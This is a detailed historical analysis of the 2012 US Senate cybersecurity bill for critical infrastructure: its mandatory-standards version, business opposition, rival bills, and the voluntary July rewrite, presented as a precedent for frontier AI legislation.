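# The defeat of the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 and the turn to voluntary measures, as a precedent for frontier AI legislation

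## Background: protecting privately owned infrastructure before 2012

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 was a bill in the United States Senate to set security standards for the computer systems behind power grids, pipelines, water supplies, banks and other critical infrastructure, most of it privately owned. The version introduced in February 2012 would have made the standards mandatory. By July its sponsors had made them voluntary, but the Senate still failed twice to end debate on the bill. Without a new statute, President Barack Obama issued an executive order within the limits of existing law, which led to a voluntary cybersecurity framework. Since 2023 Congress has faced a similar choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

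### What critical infrastructure is, and who owns it

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. *Cybersecurity* (Liu, Stevens and colleagues, 2012), a legal survey for members of Congress, starts from that definition. According to *Information Technology* (2008), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, federal policy recognised 18 critical infrastructure sectors, among them energy, banking, dams, postal services and national monuments.

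Susan Collins, a Maine Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, put the privately owned share of infrastructure at 85 percent in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2012). Five months later, her fellow sponsor Joseph Lieberman, the Connecticut independent who led the effort, said "80 to 85 percent" in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act--Motion to Proceed* (2012).

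The 85 percent figure is less well supported than its popularity suggests. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, could trace it no further back than a 2002 White House strategy, which cites no source for it. The private share also depends on what one counts. In Florida, private owners hold 77 percent of utilities, but the 23 percent in public hands serve 92 percent of the population. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Infrastructure Protection Plan* (2009) notes that most owners in the water sector are governmental or close to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says only that "much" of the infrastructure is privately owned, which seems about right. The exact share mattered little for the 2012 debate, because private companies ran many of the power plants, banks, pipelines and telephone networks that worried the senators,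 and Washington could not secure these just by giving orders to its own agencies.

### Why an owner may spend too little

A company pays the whole cost of its own security but bears only part of the loss when that security fails. Suppose a successful cyberattack on a power company would cost it $100 million in repairs and lost sales, and would cost its customers another $900 million through losses such as idle factories and spoiled food. Suppose also that the company could cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent by spending $4 million a year.

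To the company, that protection is worth 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million a year, so a sensible manager turns it down. To the company and its customers together, it is worth 1 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million a year, which is well above the price. The manager has no reason to count the customers' $900 million loss, which economists call an externality because it falls on people outside the decision.

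Lieberman made the same point with an analogy to fire. He argued that societies have building codes because bad wiring in one house endangers the neighbours too, and he cited an early example from Deuteronomy, which requires a parapet around a roof so that nobody falls off. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, made the economic argument more directly in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity* (2012), citing a warning from Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, that the marketplace would probably fail to allocate the right investment.

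Ridge (2012), Chertoff's predecessor in that job, took the other side in *Securing America's Future*. Testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, he said that owners already spent heavily on security because it was in their "overwhelming interest to do so". This is true up to a point, since the invented power company would pay up to $1 million for the same protection. The dispute is about further spending that would benefit the public but not be worth it to the owner. The Department of Homeland Security had in effect conceded this gap in 2009, when it listed among its tasks persuading executives to invest in security measures "that exceed their business case".

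A better objection is that the example assumes somebody knows how much security the $4 million buys. Real owners rarely know how much an upgrade will reduce their risk, and a regulator may know less than they do. Liu and colleagues record the argument that regulation would raise costs without improving security. An externality is therefore a reason to consider rules, but it does not show that any particular rule is worth having.

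### The partnership system, 1998 to 2011

Federal policy treated regulation as a last resort, to be used if the market failed. In July 1996, Bill Clinton appointed a commission on protecting critical infrastructure, which the Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes as the first national effort of its kind. In May 1998, he signed Presidential Decision Directive 63. In its public summary of the directive, the Clinton Administration (1998) called market incentives "the first choice" and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market". It preferred that owners take part voluntarily. The directive gave the country five years to become able to protect its critical infrastructure from serious deliberate attack.

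Each sector had a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banks or the Department of Energy for electric power, which named a senior official as liaison. That official consulted the industry and identified a private counterpart, called the sector coordinator. The two were to assess the sector's weaknesses and recommend a plan for fixing them. The administration also urged companies to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), where they could pool reports of intrusions and vulnerabilities, remove sensitive details and share the rest with one another and the government. The companies would decide how each center worked.

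George W. Bush kept this design after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and put the new Department of Homeland Security in charge of coordinating it. *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7* (Bush, 2003) stated that federal agencies "shall" assess vulnerabilities, report every year, and protect their own systems. With private owners, agencies were only to "collaborate" and "encourage". The directive also called for a national plan within a year. The National Infrastructure Protection Plan came out in June 2006, and the department revised it in 2009.

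Under the plan, owners and operators in each sector formed a sector coordinating council, and the relevant agencies formed a matching government council. The two sides met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (2009), which gave them a legal framework for planning together. In the preface to the 2009 edition, Chertoff described the arrangement as "largely voluntary".

The arrangement gave officials and companies a place to talk, but no official the power to make a company fix anything. It is harder to say whether it worked, because hardly anyone was measuring. GAO reported in October 2007 that the sectors' plans dealt with cybersecurity to varying degrees. In March 2011 an analyst told lawmakers that more than a decade of relying mainly on voluntary action was "not working", according to Nextgov's *Private sector not adequately defending U.S. cyberspace, security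 expert warns* (2011). That is one witness's judgement, though the bill's sponsors plainly shared it.

### What was already mandatory

No federal statute obliged businesses in general to protect themselves against cyberattack, as Liu and colleagues confirmed in March 2012. Congress had acted on particular industries instead. GAO counted at least 34 federal requirements for the security of private computer systems and data, spread over 10 of the 18 sectors. These were the main ones:

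| Sector | Federal requirements in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Electricity (shared with dams) | Eight standards, known as NERC CIP: control access to control systems, train staff, report incidents, prepare for recovery |
| Chemicals | Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS): high-risk plants must adopt measures to deter cyber sabotage |
| Nuclear power | Safeguards against cyberattacks that could cause radiological sabotage; fines of up to $100,000 a day per violation |
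| Banking and finance | 17 regulations, eight of them on customer information; fines under several of up to $1 million a day |
| Drinking water | Systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their vulnerability, computers included, and keep an emergency plan |
| Transportation, including pipelines | Keep designated security information confidential; enclose the control systems of liquefied natural gas facilities |

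The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. GAO pointed out in 2012 that their authority covered only part of the electricity industry. The chemical rule was a performance requirement, which set the security result a plant had to achieve and let the plant choose the method. Lieberman and Collins would later propose the same kind of rule for other industries.

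Eight sectors had no requirement: information technology, telecommunications, critical manufacturing, the defense industrial base, emergency services, government facilities, postal services and shipping, and national monuments. Everyone else's computers depend on the first two.

Even "10 of 18" overstates the coverage. The only rule for commercial facilities applied to casinos on Indian land, and the only one for food and agriculture dealt with electronic records and signatures. The water law required an assessment and an emergency plan but not repairs. Neither transportation rule set security standards for the computers that run an oil pipeline, a gap that became expensive in 2021, when a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its pipeline.

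GAO's count may also have missed some rules, because it relied on what the agencies reported and GAO did not search for rules itself. Liu and colleagues mention the Coast Guard's power to require ports and ships to produce security plans that cover communications systems, which is not on GAO's list. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2011) found that a wide variety of cybersecurity guidance was available, but companies outside all these rules did not have to follow it.

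### Statutes, executive orders and the 60-vote rule

A president could not fill most of these gaps alone. A statute can place new duties on private companies, set fines for violating them, or shield companies from lawsuits, but it must pass both houses of Congress and normally needs the president's signature. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It must be based on the Constitution or an existing statute, and the next president can revoke it.

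Neither Clinton's directive nor Bush's expanded agencies' legal powers. Bush told agencies to carry out his "consistent with applicable provisions of law". A president could press an agency to use any authority Congress had already given it over an industry's security, but where Congress had given none, he could only ask companies to cooperate.

New duties therefore had to get through the Senate, where a majority is often not enough. Senators may debate a bill without limit unless they vote to end debate. This vote, called cloture, normally requires 60 of the 100 senators. After cloture, a simple majority can pass the bill, but 41 senators acting together can prevent cloture. A bill may need cloture twice, once for the Senate to take it up and once to bring it to a final vote.

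Ending debate takes 60 votes however many senators are present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. In August 2012, the Senate vote on ending debate on the bill itself was 52 to 46. *Cybersecurity Bill Blocked by Senate Filibuster* (Congressional Digest, 2012) explains that this majority fell short. Democrats and their independent allies held 53 seats that year, so they needed at least seven Republicans, and more if any of their own side defected.

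### The "kill switch" and the White House proposal

Lieberman and Collins had already tried once, in June 2010, when they and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced S. 3480, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. Lieberman's *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset* (2010) presented the bill as a way to strengthen defenses across civilian federal networks and the most vital private ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Congress Starts Thinking Seriously About Cybersecurity* singled out the bill's performance standards as its most notable part.

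In a 2011 speech, Lieberman described how the standards would work (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Lieberman Calls for Bipartisan Leadership to Confront Cyber Threat*). The Department of Homeland Security would work with industry to identify the risks to the most critical systems. Owners would then choose their own security measures, and the department's experts would review the plans. An owner who complied with an approved plan would receive liability protection.

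The public argument over the 2010 bill was mostly about emergency powers. Section 249 would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and order owners of covered infrastructure to take emergency measures, for 30 days at a time. The press called this power an internet "kill switch". Lieberman told CNN that the government should never take over the internet, but he also said that China could disconnect parts of its own internet in wartime and that "we need to have that here, too", which did not reassure critics. The American Civil Liberties Union and allied groups asked how officials would decide which networks were critical and how free speech would be protected in an emergency.

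The sponsors replied that the section narrowed a power that presidents already had, under the Communications Act of 1934, to take over communications in time of war. That may have been a fair reading of the law, but it was unlikely to win over the public. The committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired at the end of that Congress.

The three senators tried again in February 2011, weeks after Egypt's government had cut its country off from the internet. They renamed the bill the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act and added an explicit ban on shutting down the internet. By 2012 they had dropped the emergency section. Lieberman told the Senate that people had so widely misunderstood or misrepresented it that keeping it would have put the rest of the bill at risk.

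In May 2011 the Obama administration sent Congress its own proposal. The Department of Homeland Security would identify the most critical operators and the main risks they faced, industry would draft frameworks for dealing with those risks, and each operator would write a security plan for a commercial auditor to assess. If the frameworks were weak, the department could change them. It could not fine a company or shut it down, and its main sanction was to announce publicly that an operator was not doing enough.

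Congress now had several drafts, and several committees claimed jurisdiction over cybersecurity. Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, told the committees to produce a single bill, and they took until February 2012 to do it.

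## February 2012: mandatory standards and the case against them

Lieberman and Collins introduced the merged bill, S. 2105, on February 14, 2012. Their co-sponsors were Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia and Dianne Feinstein of California, the Democrats who chaired the Commerce and Intelligence committees. Few people opposed most of the bill's nine titles, which covered subjects such as research, training and the security of the government's own networks. The dispute was over Title I, which would have let the Department of Homeland Security set binding security requirements for some privately owned systems.

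### How Title I would have worked

The U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012) would have given the department 90 days after enactment to determine which sectors faced the greatest immediate risk. The department would then have assessed the sectors one at a time, in order of risk. Each assessment would have had to consider the abilities and intentions of likely attackers, the deaths and economic harm an attack could cause, the chance that one failure would spread to other infrastructure, and how well market forces were already pushing owners to improve their security.

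The department would next designate individual systems and assets as covered critical infrastructure, the bill's term for what it would regulate. Because designation applied to systems and not to whole companies, a utility might own one covered control center and dozens of offices that the law did not touch. A system qualified only if damage or unauthorized access to it could reasonably result in one of the following:

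- an interruption of life-sustaining services, such as energy, water or food, that caused either "an extraordinary number of fatalities" or mass evacuations with a prolonged absence
- catastrophic economic damage, including the failure of a US financial market or the sustained disruption of a transportation system
- severe degradation of national security

The department had to notify the owner within 30 days, give its reasons, and review its designations at least once a year.

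It would then set performance requirements for each sector. It would have to invite proposals from owners, standards bodies, and state and local governments, collect existing industry practices, and adopt the ones that were good enough. It could write its own requirements only if none of these were adequate, which Collins called "extremely unlikely" in the Congressional Record. No requirement could make an owner use or avoid a particular commercial product.

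The bill left the content of the requirements almost entirely open. Chemical Facility Security News (2012), a blog on chemical plant regulation, noted that section 104 gave the department only one positive instruction, to make owners "remediate or mitigate identified cyber risks". The other instructions on the section's list were prohibitions.

The bill gave the department a year from enactment to issue regulations to put this into practice. Each owner would choose its own security measures and notify the department of them, keep plans for responding to incidents and staying in operation, and report significant incidents. Owners would also have to certify their compliance every year or obtain an outside assessment, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the bill, *Senate Omnibus Cybersecurity Bill Emphasizes Critical Infrastructure Protection, Information-Sharing*.

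Suppose the department designated the control center that balances electricity for a large city. A performance requirement might be that an intruder who breaks into the company's email cannot reach the controls. The company could meet it by disconnecting the two networks, installing equipment that lets data flow out of the control center but not in, or using another method. It would then certify each year that the barrier worked.

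An owner that broke the rules and did not fix the violation within "an appropriate time" would have faced civil penalties. In *Senate Cybersecurity Bill*, a critique for the Heritage Foundation, Rosenzweig (2012) pointed out that nobody yet knew how long that was. Lieberman explained that the department would propose the penalties when it wrote the regulations.

An owner could avoid the requirements by showing that its system was already secure enough. The department could not add requirements where existing regulations provided an appropriate level of security, and the president could exempt systems whose regulators already had adequate rules and enforcement. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) thought the bill would probably leave the electricity industry's existing standards unchanged. An owner could also challenge its designation, first within the department and then in the federal district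 court in Washington, but it would have had to comply in the meantime.

Owners who complied would get two benefits. If an attack exploited one of the identified risks, victims could claim ordinary compensation but not punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. The federal requirements would also override state and local rules that expressly required comparable practices for the same systems, sparing owners a second set of standards.

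The process would have taken longer than the one-year deadline suggests. That deadline applied to the regulations in section 105, while section 104 set no date for the performance requirements themselves. At the February 16 committee hearing where Ridge spoke for the Chamber, Stewart Baker, a former homeland security official who supported the bill, estimated that enforcement could take eight to ten years if an industry resisted. He wanted the secretary to be able to shorten every deadline in an emergency. This was a bad time to propose a new emergency power, because the sponsors had just dropped their emergency section to escape the "kill switch" label.

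### Which systems it would have covered

Witnesses at the hearing disagreed about whether the bill covered too much or too little. Ridge complained that its definition of covered critical infrastructure had "no walls, ceilings, or floors". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thought the threshold was too high. He said that attacks in the next few years were likely to be precise and limited, and that attackers would learn from a high threshold what to hit. He was not sure that Hurricane Katrina's economic damage would have met the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

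The bill's text is much closer to Lewis's description than to Ridge's. "An extraordinary number of fatalities" is a demanding test, and the department could not regulate a system merely because it was important. But Ridge had a point about discretion. The bill did not define "extraordinary", and it counted the sustained disruption of "a transportation system" as catastrophic without specifying how large the system had to be, so a secretary who wanted to regulate a long list of systems could probably have justified it.

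The exclusion of commercial information technology was harder to justify. The department could not designate hardware, software or supporting services such as installation and repair, or regulate their design. The sponsors thought government should set the required results and let customers put pressure on suppliers. They expected that if the control center's owner could not meet its requirement with a flawed program, it would demand a better one or buy elsewhere.

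Lewis accepted that companies did not want the government telling them how to make their products, but he thought the exemption for services would leave the country open to an attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that could take over industrial machinery. Rosenzweig objected that much malicious activity exploits flaws in the underlying code, which the bill left to the market. He also found it unclear whether the bill covered the companies that run the internet's main transmission lines. The bill's supporters were confident that the department could designate those networks, but the bill's definition of a commercial product seemed to include the service those companies sell.

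John McCain, the Arizona Republican who led the Senate opposition to the bill, suspected that the exclusion was meant to win political support. Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, came close to agreeing. She defended the exclusion partly as a way to avoid jurisdictional complications abroad, then added that "it helps move the legislation along". Cisco and Oracle had written in support of the bill, and a Microsoft vice president testified for it.

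Ridge asked why, if technology companies needed freedom from regulation to respond quickly to threats, the same logic did not apply to everyone else. The sponsors could answer that blackouts kill people, unlike a software company's lost sales, but this answer is weaker when flawed software causes the blackout.

### The Chamber's case against mandates

The Chamber agreed that the danger was real. Ridge told the senators to add the Chamber "to the chorus of people sounding the alarm", and he welcomed the parts of the bill on public awareness, international cooperation and federal networks. But he objected to Title I, which he considered unnecessary and harmful.

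Ridge thought it unnecessary because government and industry had been identifying critical infrastructure together for ten years. In his written testimony, he proposed that the department and each sector regularly publish a joint assessment of the sector's strengths and weaknesses, and that policymakers exhaust such cooperation before trying regulation. The assessments would have filled a gap, since few people were measuring the results of the partnership system, but they would not have obliged anyone to fix the weaknesses they found. Napolitano testified that no law or directive gave her department explicit authority to set a level of protection, and Lewis said the country had spent 15 years proving that voluntary incentives and information sharing did not work.

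Opponents who thought mandatory standards would do harm argued mainly that flexible rules do not stay flexible. Supporters of the bill spoke of a light touch, but Ridge warned that "a light touch can turn into a stranglehold". His example was CFATS, the anti-terrorism standards for chemical plants. He said Congress had meant those to be flexible too, but after the law passed, some members wanted to require specific technology.

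CFATS is poor evidence for this claim. Ridge said only that the program "may become very prescriptive", and he was describing pressure from members of Congress, not a change in the rules. The CFATS statute barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking any particular security measure. The program's actual problem was slowness. More than four years after the rule took effect, Napolitano could report only that officials were evaluating the plants' security plans. She told the committee that nobody was "more displeased than I am" and that the program had an action plan and new personnel. Three weeks later, the House Committee on Homeland Security took up the same problems in its hearing *The Chemical Facilities Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2012).

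This should have worried the sponsors more than it seems to have. Mark Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat, asked what the department had learned from CFATS. Napolitano replied that there were lessons about management and organization, but did not describe them. S. 2105 would have given the same department a similar job across many industries at once. An opponent could have cited CFATS to argue that the department would take years to approve anything. That argument is consistent with Baker's estimate and is a stronger objection than Ridge's.

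The bill contained protections against prescriptive rules. Owners would choose their own measures, officials could not dictate products, and industry proposals came before the department's own. But Rosenzweig explained that the secretary would decide whether an industry's proposal, an existing regulation or an owner's current security was adequate, so all the alternatives would tend to converge on what the department wanted. The bill also could not stop a later Congress from tightening the law.

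Napolitano tried to avoid the argument by calling S. 2105 "a security bill, not a regulatory bill". This was not a serious reply, because section 105 required her to "promulgate regulations". Lewis was more candid, telling the committee that he sometimes said "mandatory standards" because it sounded nicer, but that this time he wanted to say "regulation".

Ridge also predicted that companies would shift their attention from security to compliance. The sponsors could not easily dismiss this, because they believed it had already happened inside the government. Their summary, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, promised to move federal agencies "away from a culture of compliance to a culture of security". Carper said agencies had wasted millions of dollars on security reports that nobody read. Requirements based on results should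 be less prone to this than a checklist, but only if somebody tests the results, and the bill allowed owners to certify their own.

Opponents also warned that mandates would make defenses uniform, so that an attacker who got past one company's protections could get past other companies' as well. The bill did not require uniform defenses, and the control center example shows that two owners could meet the same requirement with quite different equipment. Companies worried about penalties might still have copied each other, since a method the department had already accepted would be the safest choice. It is hard to say how much this would have mattered, because so many companies already ran the same commercial software.

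The Chamber's objection to audits applied partly to a different proposal, the White House draft of May 2011, which had relied on commercial auditors. Ridge said outside audits of companies' security would be slow and costly, particularly for small businesses, and could expose confidential information. S. 2105 instead let owners certify themselves, and Rosenzweig expected most to do so at first because the assessment industry barely existed. The bill did not exempt small businesses, but few of them own a system whose failure would force a city to evacuate.

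Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, asked Napolitano whether anyone had tried to estimate the cost of compliance. She did not know, but she expected that many owners already met the necessary standard. Rosenzweig called the bill "merely an agreement to agree", because nobody could estimate the cost until the department wrote the requirements. Disconnecting a few systems from the internet might be cheap, but advanced intrusion-detection equipment might be expensive. The department had to consider "available resources", but Rosenzweig could not tell whether this amounted to a proper comparison of costs and benefits.

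Ridge's last complaint was that the duty to report any significant incident was too broad and would overwhelm officials with data. This fear was reasonable, because the bill left the department to interpret "significant". He also called the duty unfair, because legislative proposals put no comparable obligation on the government to share threat information with owners. That was wrong about S. 2105, since Section 105 required procedures under which each owner "is regularly informed" of risk assessments and identified threats.

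The Chamber's position exasperated Collins. She listed the changes the sponsors had made to satisfy it, including the exemptions, the use of existing regulators and letting owners choose their own measures, and asked Ridge whether the Chamber supported each one. He acknowledged some of them and was grateful for the effort, but the Chamber still opposed the bill. When she asked about protection from punitive damages, he said he presumed the Chamber supported it.

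The exchange suggests that further concessions on detail would not have won over the Chamber, which objected to any mandatory requirements. Baker thought the sponsors had already conceded too much to it. Collins wondered whether criticism from both sides meant they had got the balance right, though it could equally have meant that they had weakened the bill without gaining votes.

### "Information sharing first"

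The Chamber wanted Congress to pass a law to help companies and the government exchange warnings about attacks. Ridge suggested modeling it on a pilot program that gave defense contractors classified information about threats. He urged the sponsors to drop the regulation, strengthen the bill's information-sharing provisions and combine them with the House's.

Privacy and antitrust laws, and the fear of lawsuits, discouraged companies from sharing what they knew about cyber threats with one another. Napolitano said her department had sometimes waited for information while a company's lawyers checked whether it could legally report an intrusion. Title VII of S. 2105, which Feinstein had written, would have authorized this sharing and protected companies that did it in good faith. Rosenzweig called these provisions "a solid improvement over current law". He wanted Congress to pass them first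 and consider regulation later if it still seemed necessary.

The Chamber's own experience supported both sides. Collins reminded Ridge that Chinese hackers had been inside the Chamber's network for at least six months, and that the Chamber had not known until the FBI told it in May 2010. She meant that businesses could be less secure than they believed, though she assured him that the Chamber did not count as critical infrastructure under her bill. Ridge asked why the FBI had taken so long to warn the Chamber, which is a fair argument for better information sharing.

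But sharing and standards solve different problems. Consider again the power company that could spend $4 million a year on protection, where an attack would cost the company $100 million and its customers another $900 million. The company will pay only if the protection cuts the yearly chance of an attack by at least 4 percentage points, because 4 percent of $100 million is $4 million. If it counted its customers' losses too, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough. The company may learn from a government warning that the danger is greater than it thought, or that a cheaper defense exists, but the warning gives it no reason to count its customers' $900 million in losses.

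Baker made the same argument at the hearing, without the calculations. Scott Charney of Microsoft thought market forces were doing a good job on ordinary security, but added that "you cannot make a market case for the Cold War". Lewis said that the bill without its regulatory section would be "like a car without an engine".

This does not show that Congress was wrong to consider information sharing first. A law that most members supported would have done some good, and Congress might have learned from its results how much regulation was still needed. But the sponsors faced a tactical problem as well as a technical one. Business most wanted information sharing and legal protection, and a separate bill would have provided both while removing one of its reasons to accept standards.

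### The rival bills

McCain announced the Republican alternative at the hearing. He spoke for the senior Republicans on seven committees, who complained that S. 2105 had gone straight to the Senate calendar the day after it was introduced, without a committee session to amend it. Lieberman replied that the bill was essentially the one his committee had already approved, and that he had "pleaded for involvement" from senators who never took part. The Chamber of Commerce had also accused the sponsors of rushing, and Lieberman answered that the legislation had taken three years and more than 20 hearings across seven Senate committees.

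The alternative was the SECURE IT Act, S. 2151, which went to the Commerce Committee on March 1, according to LegiScan's *US SB2105* (2012). As McCain had proposed in February, it would make it easier to share information, update the criminal law on hacking, reform the rules for federal networks and direct federal research money toward cybersecurity. It contained no security standards for private infrastructure. McCain described this as a cooperative relationship with the private sector and said that under S. 2105 "unelected bureaucrats" would write prescriptive rules for American businesses.

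The House moved faster, with a narrower bill. The Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), H.R. 3523, would have let the government share classified threat information with approved companies, and let companies share threat information with one another and with the government. It would have protected companies that acted in good faith from lawsuits. Participation was voluntary, and the bill set no standards. In February, Johnson had asked Napolitano whether she could support CISPA if the larger bill, S. 2105, stalled. She replied that S. 2105 was much stronger and more comprehensive.

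The House passed CISPA on April 26 by 248 votes to 168, with 42 Democrats in favor and 28 Republicans against. The White House had threatened a veto the day before, objecting that the bill did too little to protect privacy and nothing to secure core critical infrastructure. So the part of the agenda that everyone supposedly supported also had serious opponents, and the Senate never took up the bill.

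Some House Republicans had been willing to go further. Napolitano reminded the senators that a Republican task force had recommended that Congress consider limited, carefully targeted regulation of particular critical infrastructures. Dan Lungren, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 3674, the U.S. House of Representatives' *PRECISE Act of 2011* (2012), which was less strict than S. 2105. The department would assess the risks to private systems only if the owners asked and it had the resources. It would also collect existing performance standards and work with the agencies that already regulated an industry to add the best ones to those agencies' rules. A House subcommittee had approved the bill about two weeks before S. 2105 appeared, according to AMWA, an association of large public water utilities.

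On April 18 the full Homeland Security Committee approved H.R. 3674 by 16 votes to 13, but only after Lungren had removed the provisions on standards. A draft amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2012), dated April 23, repeated the January bill's section on the department's authority, apparently so that members could add it to CISPA. Three days later the House passed CISPA without any infrastructure standards, and the full House never voted on H.R. 3674. Even if the Senate had passed S. 2105 that spring, it would have had to negotiate with a House that had approved no standards.

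## July 2012: the voluntary rewrite and why business still opposed it

### How the sponsors came to give up mandates

By late spring the February bill was stuck. Its sponsors wanted binding standards, McCain's group wanted little beyond information sharing, and neither side had 60 votes. Sheldon Whitehouse and Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, circulated a draft they hoped both sides could accept. Under the draft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Senators propose compromise cybersecurity bill*, the Department of Homeland Security would encourage owners to improve their security without requiring it. Owners who met "baseline performance goals" would receive liability protection, government funding and technical help. An aide to Lieberman called the draft encouraging but said the senator remained a "staunch advocate" of mandates.

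The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had rejected the draft by June 8. Its analysis, *Whitehouse-Kyl-Mikulski-Graham Cybersecurity Proposal*, put "voluntary" in quotation marks, with some justification, because the draft would have required some owners to hand over an outside assessment of their security if the government saw a "national security need". Officials could then have published the assessment. The Chamber also thought the draft would let agencies require the performance goals. As a "true compromise", it proposed that senators pass SECURE IT and combine it with CISPA, both of which it already supported.

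Some former security officials were more flexible. On June 6 Michael Chertoff, two former directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and three others wrote to the Senate's leaders, and Whitehouse put their letter in the Congressional Record on July 11. They wanted standards for power, water, pipelines and banking, but said these could be "minimally required or promoted" through incentives such as liability protection. Whitehouse told the Senate the same day that owners must be required to reach adequate security, but that he would negotiate over how they did so. The July bill did not meet that condition, because most owners could have ignored its standards.

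On July 17, a technology trade group's post in Security Magazine's *The Senate and Cybersecurity* (2012) reported that Lieberman was considering adding parts of the Whitehouse-Kyl draft to his bill. Two days later he introduced the rewritten bill, S. 3414, with Collins, Rockefeller, Feinstein and Carper. Collins was the only Republican among the five, and Kyl did not cosponsor the bill.

In his July 31 floor statement, *Where we are, How Far We've Come*, Lieberman (2012) said that his side still strongly believed in mandates, but that "if we all stuck to our guns, no legislation would have moved." He credited Kyl, Whitehouse, Roy Blunt, Chris Coons and Dan Coats with narrowing the gap. He had been blunter when he announced the bill, which gave his opponents their best quotation. *Senators revive US cybersecurity bill, with changes* (Lever, 2012) reported him saying that the sponsors would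 "try carrots instead of sticks", and that if carrots failed, a future Congress would "adopt a more coercive system".

### How the July bill would have worked

The February bill had put the Department of Homeland Security in charge. The July version of the Senate bill instead proposed a National Cybersecurity Council, chaired by the secretary of homeland security. Its members would come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies, and the agencies that already oversaw particular industries.

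The Council would choose one of its member agencies to assess cyber risks across all sectors within 180 days, then study each sector in turn, starting with the most exposed. Companies could decide whether to contribute information. The Council would use these assessments to identify categories of critical cyber infrastructure and the owners in each.

The test for identification was a little looser than in February. An attack now had to be capable of causing "a mass casualty event" rather than an extraordinary number of deaths, and a mass evacuation counted even if people could soon go home. The sponsors could loosen the test because identification no longer led to binding standards. They kept the exemption for commercial information technology.

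The Council would have had to notify owners within 10 days of identifying a category, and owners could have challenged the decision. It would also have had to notify Congress, and the identification would have taken effect 60 days later. The section's heading mentions disapproval, but its text provides only for a delay, so Congress would have had to pass another law to stop an identification. The law firm WilmerHale nevertheless told clients, in *Senate To Consider Compromise Cybersecurity Legislation*, that Congress could "disapprove" an identification during the 60 days.

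Industry would have the first chance to write the standards, which the bill called voluntary cybersecurity practices. The sector coordinating councils, the industry groups from the old partnership system, would have 180 days from enactment to propose practices for their sectors. Within a year of enactment, the Council would have to adopt the proposals that dealt adequately with the risks and amend or add to the rest. If an industry group proposed nothing, the Council would write that sector's practices itself. As in the February bill, each practice would set a result to achieve and could not require a particular product.

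The timetable was poor. Industry groups were supposed to propose remedies for the risks the government identified, but their proposals were due on the same day as its first assessment. The detailed studies of each sector would come even later. Some groups would have had to guess which risks to address, or miss the deadline and let the Council write the practices.

An owner seeking certification would choose its own security measures. It would then either certify in writing, under penalty of perjury, that these satisfied the practices, or submit an outside assessor's report. The Council would have to certify any owner that did either. If the Council later found that an owner fell short, it would tell the owner and help it fix the problem, and it would revoke the certificate if the owner did not fix it promptly. Owners would not be fined for falling short, but an owner that lied in its certification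 would risk prosecution.

Under the February bill, the department could have required the utility in the earlier example, whose control center balances electricity for a large city, to make sure that an intruder in its email system could not reach the controls. It could also have fined the utility for failing. Under the July bill, the Council could have adopted the same goal as a voluntary practice, but the utility could have decided that it cost too much and done nothing, unless an existing regulator required it to act.

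### Whether the carrots were large enough

Certified owners would get faster security clearances for their staff, priority for technical help, and warnings about current threats. If an attack exploited a risk that the government had identified, an owner in "substantial compliance" with the practices would not have to pay punitive damages. The bill would also have required a study of whether the government should favor certified companies in its purchasing.

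These rewards were modest. The invented power company from earlier would not spend $4 million a year on protection that saved it only $1 million, so certification would have to be worth another $3 million a year. At a 2 percent yearly chance of a successful attack, immunity from punitive damages would be worth that much only if the company expected to pay $150 million in such damages after each attack. Paul Rosenzweig argued in his second critique for the Heritage Foundation that a company making any reasonable effort would almost certainly escape punitive damages anyway. If he was right, immunity, the main incentive, was worth very little. Clearances and threat warnings had some value, but probably not $3 million a year to a company like this one.

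The February bill had already offered compliant owners the same protection from punitive damages, so the July rewrite removed the penalties without increasing the main reward. It also took away a benefit, since the February bill's federal requirements would have overridden comparable state rules. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Section-by-Section Revised Cybersecurity Act of 2012*, shows that the July bill left state law almost entirely alone.

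Rosenzweig also objected to using threat information as a reward. If a power plant is truly critical, he argued, the government should warn it about an attack whether or not it has joined a program. His objection is hard to answer. The bill separately required the Council to develop procedures for informing owners generally about threats, so those who stayed out would still have received some information, but it promised real-time information only to certified owners.

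### What stayed compulsory

Owners could not opt out of reporting incidents. Section 102(b)(4) required the Council to set up procedures under which each owner of critical cyber infrastructure "shall report significant cyber incidents". Lever mistakenly described this as a voluntary reporting system. The sponsors wrote in their summary that owners "must report", and section 106 refers to incident information that owners are "required" to submit. But the reporting section included no penalty for owners that failed to report.

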